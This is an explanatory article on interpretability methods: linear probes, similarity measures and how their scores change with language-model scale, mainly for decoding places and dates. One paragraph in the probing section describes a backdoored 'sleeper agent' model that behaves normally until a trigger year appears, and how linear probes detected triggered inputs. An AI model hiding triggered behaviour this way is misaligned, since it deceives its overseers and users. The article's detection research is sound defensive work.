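# How linear-probe accuracy and representational similarity change with model scale

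## What do linear probes and similarity measures tell us about a model?

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the program does some task well. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Researchers have two common tools for examining the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. With a *linear probe*, they try to read a known fact, such as a city's longitude, out of those numbers. With a measure of *representational similarity*, they compare how two models arrange the same inputs.

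Linear-probe accuracy and representational similarity scores both tend to rise as models grow. How researchers compute these scores strongly affects whether the rise is a reliable sign of what models have learned and whether it could help forecast what later models will do.

### Layers, activations and scale

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer takes in a list of numbers, adds something to each number and passes the result on. That list is the token's *activation* at that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes activations in a transformer, the standard design for language models, as a running sum. The activation after layer 10 equals the token's starting list plus everything the first ten layers have added. The length of the list is the layer's width. In Meta's Llama-2 models, the width ranges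 from 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version to 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, or the training compute, which is the total arithmetic used in training and is roughly proportional to the product of the other two. All three usually increase together, partly because developers follow a rule for scaling model size and data together. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports an experiment with more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concludes that each doubling of a model's size should come with a doubling of its training tokens, which takes about four times the compute.

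A model with more parameters can also perform worse. The same paper compares Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion but was trained on four times as much data with the same compute. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks. Parameter count doesn't fully explain probe results either. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found a striking gap in probe accuracy between the Llama-2 models and Pythia, a family of open research models, even though both families include a model of about 7 billion parameters. They suspect the gap comes from the training text, which was 2 trillion tokens for Llama-2 and 300 billion for Pythia.

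### Why forecasters want internal measures

Researchers usually measure AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks it examined, 29 had high or very high saturation.

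Scores on even a fresh benchmark can be hard to extrapolate. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the rest, scores were noisy or trendless, got worse with scale, changed direction, or stayed flat and then jumped. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a better metric removes some but not all of this irregularity.

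Activations are an obvious place to look for something steadier. They also hold more information than the output does. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites probing work that recovered sentence structure, factual associations and the correct answer when the model's output was false.

### How a linear probe works

To take a simple example, Gurnee and Tegmark started with 39,585 names of places around the world, each with a known latitude and longitude. They ran each name through the model and saved the activation at the name's last token in every layer. For each layer, this gives a table $A$ with a row for each of the $n$ places and a column for each of the $d$ numbers in the activation. A second table, $Y$, holds the true coordinates. They trained only the probe and kept the language model frozen.

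The probe is a table of weights $W$ that turns activations into predicted coordinates by multiplying and adding. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted it by *ridge regression*:

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second is a penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty matters because the probe has thousands of weights for each coordinate, enough to memorise a good part of the training examples. To choose $\lambda$, the researchers left out one training example at a time and checked which value best predicted the left-out examples. The right-hand side of the formula gives the best weights directly, without a long training process; $I$ is the identity matrix.

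Probe accuracy also depends on the layer. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a separate probe at each layer and found that accuracy rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. In a table comparing models of different sizes, they used the probe at 60% of each model's depth. Reporting each model's best layer instead would give deeper models more chances of a high score by luck. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to report the trend across layers as well as the peak.

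The last step is to score the probe on items that played no part in fitting it. For a property that varies continuously, such as latitude, the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average of the true values. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction. Zero means the probe does no better than guessing the average every time, and on held-out items the score can go below zero. High values can flatter: an R² of 0.9 still leaves errors whose typical size is about a third of the natural spread in the data, since the square root of 0.1 is 0.32.

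When the property is a category, such as whether a square on a board is empty, the probe is a linear classifier. It computes a weighted sum for each category and picks the category with the highest sum. *Accuracy* is the share of held-out items it labels correctly, which means little without a baseline. If 80% of squares are empty, labeling every square "empty" gives 80% accuracy.

For yes-or-no properties, researchers often prefer *AUC* (or AUROC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

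$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac12 P(s^+ = s^-)$$

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, however rare the positives are. Barez and colleagues describe a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in its input. Simple linear probes on its activations identified the triggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99, though the examples used to fit the probes contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

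### Decodable information need not be used

A good probe score shows that a property is *decodable*, meaning that a simple formula can recover it from the activations. It does not show that the model uses the property to produce its output. Barez and colleagues give the example of "leftover" information, which an early layer computes and no later layer uses. The probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech.

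Gurnee and Tegmark raise a subtler worry about their own maps. A model's activations might contain one direction for "is in France", another for "is in Japan" and so on, but no other geography. A probe could still predict latitude fairly well by weighting each country's direction by that country's latitude, which would place every city at the centre of its country. The probe would then have learned where the countries are from the researchers' labels, and the model would have supplied only which country each place is in.

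This is one reason to keep probes linear, since a more flexible probe can compute more on its own. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports the common view that linear probes reveal features the model uses while complex ones may infer features it doesn't, but adds that some of the field's assumptions have better support than others. Even a high score from a linear probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. A low score is ambiguous too, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

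To find out what a model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In *amnesic probing*, they take the probe's direction $w$ and delete that component from the activation $h$:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Researchers then run the rest of the model on $\tilde h$, the representation with the information deleted. If performance drops, the model was probably using that information, though deletion can also damage neighbouring information. If performance holds up, the test doesn't settle whether the model uses the information, since it may carry the same information elsewhere.

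Another approach, *activation patching*, swaps in activations from a different input and checks whether the output changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies it to image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations that correspond to the objects flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from those activations, but swapping them no longer affected the answer. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that in models that process strings of nested brackets, all three variables studied were decodable, but the causal evidence pointed to specific attention pathways (the routes by which a transformer moves information between tokens).

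So probe accuracy can overstate or understate a property's role in a model. This limits its use for tracking models over time, but it can still be a useful indicator without being a cause, provided it keeps changing with the thing it indicates, which people can check.

### Comparing two models without labels

Comparing the activations of two models number by number makes no sense, because the order of the numbers is arbitrary and one model may have 4,096 of them where the other has 8,192. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, instead measure how similar every pair of items is inside each model, then compare the two sets of results. This works even if the models don't share a coordinate system, as long as both process the same items.

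Rotating all of a model's activations together leaves every distance between items unchanged, and doubling them changes only the units, so Kornblith and colleagues argue that neither should affect a similarity measure. But they argue against measures that are unaffected by every reversible linear transformation, including those that stretch some directions and squash others. Such a measure would give the same result for almost any activations once the layer was at least as wide as the number of items. This is the normal situation, for example with 1,000 items and 4,096 numbers per activation.

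**Mutual k-nearest-neighbour score (mutual kNN).** For each item $i$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in model A, call that set $S_A(i)$, and do the same in model B. The score is the average share of neighbours in common over all $n$ items:

$$m_{\mathrm{NN}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_A(i) \cap S_B(i)|}{k}$$

This is the main measure in Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the best-known statement of the claim that models' representations converge as the models improve. To compare language models with image models, they gave the image models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the pictures' captions, with $k$ set to 10.

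The arithmetic is easy to follow with five cities and two imaginary models whose activations are only one number wide:

| | Lisbon | Madrid | Paris | Warsaw | Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Model B | 0 | 10 | 85 | 60 | 100 |

In model A, Warsaw is 4 away from Paris, 5 from Moscow, 6 from Madrid and 7 from Lisbon, so with $k = 2$ its nearest neighbours are Paris and Moscow.

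| City | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | Madrid, Paris | Madrid, Warsaw | 1/2 |
| Madrid | Lisbon, Paris | Lisbon, Warsaw | 1/2 |
| Paris | Madrid, Lisbon | Moscow, Warsaw | 0 |
| Warsaw | Paris, Moscow | Paris, Moscow | 1 |
| Moscow | Warsaw, Paris | Paris, Warsaw | 1 |

The shares add up to 3, and dividing by five cities gives a score of 0.6, which is only 0.1 above chance. Each city has four possible neighbours, so if two were picked at random, half of them would match on average, for a score of 0.5. In general the chance level is $k/(n-1)$, which is about 0.01 for 1,024 items and $k = 10$. Reports of a raw score should therefore include $k$ and $n$, and real activations can require further corrections.

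Mutual kNN ignores the order of neighbours within each set. Moscow's nearest neighbour is Warsaw in A and Paris in B, but Moscow still gets full marks. Mutual kNN also ignores distances, except to determine which cities are neighbours. If nearness is measured by straight-line distance, shifting all the activations by the same amount makes no difference, but it does with cosine similarity, which compares angles. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) describes a Jaccard version, which divides by the number of cities that appear in either set instead of by $k$. It gives 0.53 on the same data, so scores from the two versions aren't interchangeable.

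**Centred kernel alignment (CKA).** Here the whole table of similarities counts, including those between items that have nothing to do with each other. Let $X$ and $Y$ now hold the two models' activations for the same items, one row per item, with each column's average subtracted. Multiplying rows together gives each model a table of similarities between items, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products and rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1:

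$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{tr}(LL)}} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This is the linear version, which Kornblith and colleagues mostly use. Rotating, uniformly scaling or shifting all the activations doesn't change it, but changing the relative sizes of the distances between them does. When each activation is a single number, the measure equals the squared correlation between the two models' numbers, which is 0.66 for the five cities.

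Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They then switched to nearest neighbours, arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Their argument is reasonable, but how strong a trend appears can depend on whether the measure is local or global.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA).** This method came from neuroscience, where researchers used it to compare brain recordings. It lists the distance between every pair of items in each model and then correlates the two lists:

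$$\mathrm{RSA} = \rho_s\big(\mathrm{vec}(D^A),\, \mathrm{vec}(D^B)\big)$$

$D^A$ and $D^B$ are the tables of distances, $\mathrm{vec}$ lists the distance for each pair once, and $\rho_s$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each number with its rank. The score runs from −1 to 1. RSA reflects the order of the distances and ignores their exact size, as *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out, so any distortion that preserves the order leaves the score unchanged. With straight-line distances, rotating the activations also leaves the score unchanged. The original version measured the similarity of two items by the correlation between their activations, and Klabunde and colleagues note that rotation can change that correlation.

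The five cities make ten pairs. Lisbon and Moscow are the farthest apart in both models, but Paris and Moscow are the third-farthest pair in A and the second-closest in B. Across all ten pairs, the rank correlation between the distances in A and those in B is 0.45. The similarity between the two models is therefore 0.6, 0.66 or 0.45 depending on the measure, and no single one of these values is correct.

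### Agreement is not accuracy

A probe compares a model with labelled facts, so it can test only properties that someone has thought to label. Because similarity measures use no labels, they are easy to apply to almost any collection of text or images, but they cannot detect mistakes that two models share.

A third model, C, has activations equal to model B's multiplied by −3. The similarity between B and C is 1, the maximum, on all three measures, yet both models wrongly place Paris between Warsaw and Moscow. Fitting a straight line from activations to the cities' true longitudes reveals the error. The line accounts for over 99% of the variance in longitude for model A, but 63% for B and C. These figures are only illustrative, since the example has five cities and none were held out. Two models could share a mistake like this because they learned from the same flawed text.

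A high similarity score also does not guarantee similar behaviour. Klabunde and colleagues stress that models can produce different outputs despite seemingly similar representations, and similar outputs despite quite different ones.

The two tools are still mathematically linked. Harvey and Lipshutz (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that CKA and some related measures amount to an average over many decoding tasks. Roughly, the average measures how closely the two models' best linear readouts would match across these tasks, each of which involves predicting one property. A high CKA therefore means that probes on the two models would tend to give similar predictions, whether or not those predictions are right. Because CKA is an average, two models can have a high score and still differ on the one property, such as latitude, that a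 researcher cares about.

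## Are places and dates easier to decode from larger language models?

When researchers train probes on several sizes of the same language model, the probes usually predict coordinates and dates more accurately from the larger versions. The improvement is small for some datasets and large for others. The most detailed measurements come from Llama-2 and Pythia, both released in 2023.

Earlier attempts used much smaller models. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) reports average errors of 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres for city and country coordinates, though larger models did somewhat better. According to Gurnee and Tegmark, the largest model in that study had 345 million parameters, about 1/200 as many as the largest Llama-2 model.

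### Six sets of names

Gurnee and Tegmark collected 186,669 names and headlines in six datasets. The largest contains the world places described earlier. The US dataset includes counties, zip codes and colleges. The New York City dataset lists schools, churches, public housing and other sites from the city's open data. The other three datasets have dates instead of coordinates. One covers historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, another covers songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and the third contains *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

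The researchers left out world places whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 5,000 views over three years, because a model may have seen little text about them. Most of the New York entries are much more obscure. To keep near-duplicates from inflating the scores, the researchers put all the buildings of one complex, such as a university, in either the training set or the test set, and did the same with all the works of one artist or author.

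They then ran every name through three Llama-2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and six Pythia models (160 million to 6.9 billion), and fitted a probe at each layer. The probes were more accurate for larger models on all six datasets.

### What a tenfold increase in size buys

The 70-billion-parameter model is ten times the size of the smallest, so the difference between their scores is the gain for a tenfold increase in parameters. For the two smaller steps, the gain has to be rescaled:

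$$\text{gain per tenfold increase} = \frac{R^2_{\text{larger}} - R^2_{\text{smaller}}}{\log_{10}(N_{\text{larger}} / N_{\text{smaller}})}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters. On this logarithmic scale, going from 7 to 13 billion is 0.27 of a tenfold increase, and going from 13 to 70 billion is the other 0.73. For headlines, R² rises by 0.081 in the first step, or 0.30 per tenfold increase, and by 0.101 in the second, or 0.14 per tenfold increase.

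| Dataset | Names | R², 7B | R², 13B | R², 70B | Gain per tenfold, 7B to 13B | Gain per tenfold, 13B to 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
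| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Across the same three models, gains in decoding shrink with scale for world places and headlines but grow for New York.

Gains must slow as a score approaches its maximum of 1, but that explains only part of the slowing. The share of variance that the probe fails to explain can keep shrinking at a steady rate even when the score is near 1. For world places, this share shrinks by 39% per tenfold increase in model size in the first step and 19% in the second. For New York, it shrinks by 8% and then 21%, so the curves still bend in opposite directions.

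Three models are very few for judging the shape of a curve, though. If the world scores lay on a straight line, the middle model would score 0.889 instead of 0.896, a difference small enough to be noise. The middle scores for US places, historical figures, and the songs, films and books are also less than 0.01 from the line, which could be noise too. Only the middle scores for headlines (0.03 above the line) and New York (0.02 below it) are further away.

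Gurnee and Tegmark read the New York result as a sign that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Garg reran the probe on the 7-billion-parameter model and got almost exactly the published score, 0.218. A predictor he trained only on the spelling of the names, without a language model, reached an R² of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). The smallest Llama-2 model scores below that range and the largest scores within it. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, so the larger model's activations may simply preserve such clues better.

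### Size is not the only difference between models

The Llama-2 models were all trained on the same amount of text, so comparing them isolates the effect of parameter count fairly well, although the larger models also used more training compute. Size alone can't explain the differences between families, because Llama-2 did much better than Pythia even when both had about 7 billion parameters.

In a reanalysis titled *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found much of the same information in static embeddings (fixed word vectors). His probes on Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.87 for world places and 0.78 for year of death, close to the original results, while those on Pythia-2.8B reached 0.74 and 0.70. Pythia-2.8B is also 2.5 times smaller, but at the rates in the table above, the size difference would explain only about 0.02 of the 0.13 gap on world places. This estimate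 is rough, since small models may improve faster with scale than large ones.

Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the gap between Llama-2 and Pythia to Llama-2's much larger training text, but they didn't test this by varying the amount of text alone. The two families also differ in training content and tokenizer. Still, plotting probe accuracy against training compute would at least separate the two 7-billion-parameter models, which share the same horizontal position when accuracy is plotted against parameter count.

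*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) used the world dataset to test many more model families, including GPT-2, OPT, BERT and Pythia. Accuracy rose consistently with size, and even tiny models gave recognisable maps. But BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model three times its size, and XLM-R, a multilingual model, did worse than comparable models.

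They also tested whether larger models score better just because their activations are longer. They attached a copy of each activation to itself, which doubled its length, and accuracy fell slightly. This is a weak test because a ridge probe can split each weight equally between the two copies, which only halves the penalty on large weights. The additional numbers in a larger model's activations aren't copies, and they could help a probe even if none of them has much to do with geography.

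Godey and colleagues found that probe error fell on every continent as models grew, but that the differences between countries grew relative to the average error. Probes tended to do better on places in countries whose names appeared more often in a sample of Pythia's training text.

Image models allow a cleaner comparison between the effects of size and training method. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) used ridge probes to predict where photographs were taken. Among models trained only on images, larger ones did better. But a 7-billion-parameter image-only model did worse than MetaCLIP-huge, which has 600 million parameters and was trained on images paired with text. Both models' training data came from the same dataset, so the text seems to have mattered more than the tenfold difference in size.

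### The choice of probe and prompt

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether a more flexible probe would predict places and dates more accurately. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network with 256 hidden units never raised R² by more than 0.02. On world places, R² rose from 0.911 to 0.926 for the largest model, while on New York places it fell for all three models. They take this as strong evidence that the models store coordinates and dates in a linear form, or at least one that a linear probe can read.

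For headlines, the apparent effect of model size depends on the probe. With the smallest model, the flexible probe scored 0.467 and the linear probe 0.564, while with the largest model their scores were nearly equal. A tenfold increase in size therefore raised the score by 0.27 with the flexible probe but by 0.18 with the linear one, even though both used the same activations. The flexible probe may have overfitted on the smallest model, but whatever the reason, the choice of probe can account for part of a trend like this.

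Putting a prompt before a place name that asked for its latitude and longitude made little or no difference to probe accuracy, and neither did a hint that the place was in New York. Ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy considerably, and writing the name in capitals lowered it somewhat. For headlines, adding a full stop and probing the activation there worked better than probing the last word.

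### Leaving out whole countries

A probe can do well by using country membership alone if the test places come from the same countries as the training places. To make this shortcut harder to use, Gurnee and Tegmark removed one country at a time from the probe's training data and tested the probe on it. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years.

The score for these tests is *proximity error*. For a town in Peru, this is the share of all places that the probe puts closer to the town's true position than it puts the town itself. Zero is best, and random guessing gives 0.5.

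| Left out of probe training | Error, 7B | Error, 13B | Error, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country (world places) | 0.170 | 0.156 | 0.164 |
| A state (US places) | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.188 |
| A borough (New York places) | 0.473 | 0.470 | 0.433 |
| A century (historical figures) | 0.133 | 0.126 | 0.119 |
| A decade (songs, films and books) | 0.158 | 0.152 | 0.122 |
| A year (headlines) | 0.264 | 0.235 | 0.200 |

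For countries, the tenfold increase in model size made almost no difference. Probes on all three models did much better than chance on countries left out of their training data, but far worse than on countries included in it, where the errors were about 0.07. They tended to place a left-out country in roughly the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the models themselves represent geography, and accept that a hierarchy of features for countries and larger regions could produce the same result.

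This test makes the rise in R² on world places look less impressive. Probes on larger models were no better at locating places in a country left out of training, as they should have been if larger models had a better map of the world. Even with every country included in training, the proximity error was 0.071 for both the smallest and the largest model. The proximity errors give each country equal weight, so R² may have risen because of countries with many entries.

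Dates seem easier to decode from the larger models, with errors falling on all three datasets. But predicting dates in a century left out of the probe's training data is easier than predicting locations in a left-out country, because the training data usually includes dates both before and after that century. For historical figures, leaving out the century hardly raised the error.

These scores don't measure whether a model uses the information. Gurnee and Tegmark did find single neurons in Llama-2-7B whose activity tracked dates, and when they set one of these neurons to different values, the model's predictions of the decade a work was released changed. They ran this experiment only on the smallest model, so it can't show whether larger models make more use of what a probe can decode.

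### Few tests on newer models

Much of the follow-up work still uses Llama-2. Garg and Barenholtz confirmed the original scores on the 7-billion-parameter version, and *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) applies a new kind of probe to two of the six datasets on the same model. No published study appears to have repeated the probing on all six datasets with several sizes of a model family from 2025 or 2026.

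*Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (Decoupes and Guille, 2026) comes closest to a replication. Decoupes and Guille fitted probes to the coordinates of 100 French cities and tested them on 900 others, using models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. Precision tended to increase with model size from 500 million to 32 billion parameters. Because all the cities are in France, a probe can't succeed by distinguishing countries, although it could still distinguish regions such as Brittany. The probes are probably quite noisy because they were fitted to only 100 cities.

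Decoupes and Guille had to compress each parameter of the 70- and 72-billion-parameter models to 4 bits to fit the models on one graphics card. The compressed models did no better than uncompressed ones with 7 or 14 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether the trend continues beyond 32 billion. Prompts also mattered much more than in Gurnee and Tegmark's original study, and asking where the city was improved results a lot. One possible reason for the difference is that Decoupes and Guille probed the last layer, while Gurnee and Tegmark's main comparison used a layer 60% of the way through.

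Size had no clear effect in the vision-language models that Locatelli and colleagues tested, which included Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The prompt also made a big difference here. R² fell below zero in some of Gemma's later layers when there was no prompt, and reached 0.88 for Qwen on photographs of landmarks when the prompt asked for coordinates. Differences this large could easily hide a modest effect of size.

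Other recent studies vary model size but probe for relations between dates instead of individual dates. *The Other Mind* (2025) covers Llama and Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, and its probes predict the distance between two years, defined in three ways. *Date Fragments* (2025) trains probes on four sizes of Qwen2.5 to detect whether two dates are the same.

Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, tested the newest models in this line of work, five Qwen3 models with 600 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probes estimate how many sentences have passed since a document last changed language or topic. The probes worked at every size, but two measures of how the activations encode the count showed no steady trend with size. There is less reason to expect more parameters to help with this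 count than with the location of a bridge in New York, because a model can work out the count from the document but must have learned the location in training.

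## How much of the improvement comes from word statistics or from the probe itself?

A town's name tends to appear in text near the names of its neighbours, the local language and the local currency. Word co-occurrence counts therefore contain a good deal of geographic information, which a probe can use whether or not a language model has built anything like a map. Larger models also make probing easier for reasons unrelated to geography. For example, they have longer activation vectors and more layers to choose from. Both effects could raise probe scores even if the larger model represents the world no more accurately.

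### Probing word vectors alone

Barenholtz reran the place and date probes on static embeddings to see how much of their accuracy word statistics could account for. His main set, GloVe, has 300 numbers per word and was trained on 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news text. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name, then fitted a ridge probe using Gurnee and Tegmark's train-test split.

| What the prediction uses | R², latitude / longitude | R², year of death | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude |
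|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Only the correct country or century | 0.96 / 0.97 | 1.00 | 0 |

Averaged word vectors reached more than half of Llama-2-7B's score without processing any context. fastText, another set of static vectors, did slightly better, with an average R² of 0.59 over the two coordinates.

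One weakness of averaging GloVe vectors is that GloVe ignores capital letters, so a town called Reading gets the vector for the verb. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. It learns each vector from the words around links to that article and from the articles it shares links with. These *entity vectors* are still static, but each belongs to one place or person. They exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures, so he compared all the methods again on those items only.

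| What the prediction uses | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec word vectors | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
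| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

The entity vectors have nearly the same R² as Pythia-2.8B on places, and their R² on years of death is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B's. On places, however, the language models have much lower median errors. Llama-2-7B's is 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the entity vectors, and Pythia's is half that of the entity vectors. R² is based on squared errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong side of the world can lower it substantially even when most predictions are good.

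Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison also favours the entity vectors in two ways. A language model has to work out which of several places called Reading is meant, whereas he matched each place to the right vector in advance. The entity vectors and the place list also both come from Wikipedia. He presents the vectors as proof that fixed word associations can produce scores this high, and leaves open whether language models do something different.

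The result also holds outside geography. Averaged word vectors separated sentences describing pain from closely matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models.

### Why word statistics contain a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical explanation. Static embeddings mostly encode how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict:

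$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear close together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies. Karkada and colleagues prove that if $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between two places, or the gap between two years, the main components of the embeddings must be waves. The first wave rises and falls slowly across the map or timeline, and later ones rise and fall faster.

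A linear probe can add such waves together to recover the coordinate itself. In the simplest case, a position $x$ between −1 and 1 on a scale that wraps around is

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \tfrac12 \sin 2\pi x + \tfrac13 \sin 3\pi x - \dots\right)$$

The first wave gives an R² of 0.61, three waves give 0.83, and ten give 0.94. Each further wave adds finer detail but raises the score by less than the one before. Karkada and colleagues derive a bound on the share of variance left unexplained by a probe that uses $r$ components. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/r$ for a timeline but only $1/\sqrt{r}$ for a two-dimensional map, where halving it takes four times as many components. A larger model might therefore score higher simply because its activations preserve more of the weaker components.

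When Karkada and colleagues deleted all the statistics on how often months appear with other months, the embeddings still arranged the months in a circle. This is because other words also vary with the time of year, as "ski" appears more often with December and "beach" with August. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry and finds the predicted structure for celestial objects in word embeddings from just four astronomy books.

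Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names helps predict where the places are. Names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of western places are closer to American universities such as Purdue. Names of southern places are closer to "dengue". No single word is enough to locate a place, but similarity to some words correlates with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

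Karkada and colleagues proved their results for word embeddings. They also found similar shapes in large language models, but this doesn't show that the models contain nothing else. Barenholtz tested the overlap more directly by removing from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the static vectors. This removed a third or less of the variation, yet R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions made almost no difference.

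### Most of the gain comes from finding the right country

A predictor that puts every place at the average position for its country reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. That is because places vary mostly between countries. The share of variance between groups is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g (\bar y_g - \bar y)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of places in country $g$, $\bar y_g$ is their average coordinate and $\bar y$ is the average over all places.

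The smallest and largest Llama-2 models, at 0.881 and 0.911, therefore both score below what knowing only the correct country would give. Better recognition of countries could account for the whole rise between them. This is only a possibility, because Barenholtz didn't test any model larger than 7 billion parameters, but it fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that larger models did no better on countries left out of the probe's training data.

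To measure how well the predictions locate places within a country, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true positions, then correlated what was left. Llama-2-7B did best, but its correlations were only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When he discarded this within-country detail by replacing each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

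These weak correlations partly reflect how Barenholtz fitted the probe. A probe fitted to the whole world gains the most accuracy by telling countries apart. When he removed country membership from the activations and fitted a new probe to the remainder, the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53 for Llama-2-7B, and to 0.47 and 0.49 for Pythia-2.8B. When he also removed the rest of the GloVe information, Llama-2-7B's correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So the activations contain a fair amount of information about local geography that GloVe lacks, though it contributes little to the overall score.

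None of the methods could predict coordinates on a continent left out of the probe's training data. With each continent left out in turn, Llama-2-7B's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than guessing the average, and GloVe's was −0.52 and −0.89. This is a severe test, since a probe trained without the Americas has hardly any far-western longitudes to learn from. The language models did better on dates. With blocks of several centuries left out, Llama-2-7B scored 0.19 and Pythia-2.8B 0.11, while GloVe scored −0.11 and the entity vectors −0.27.

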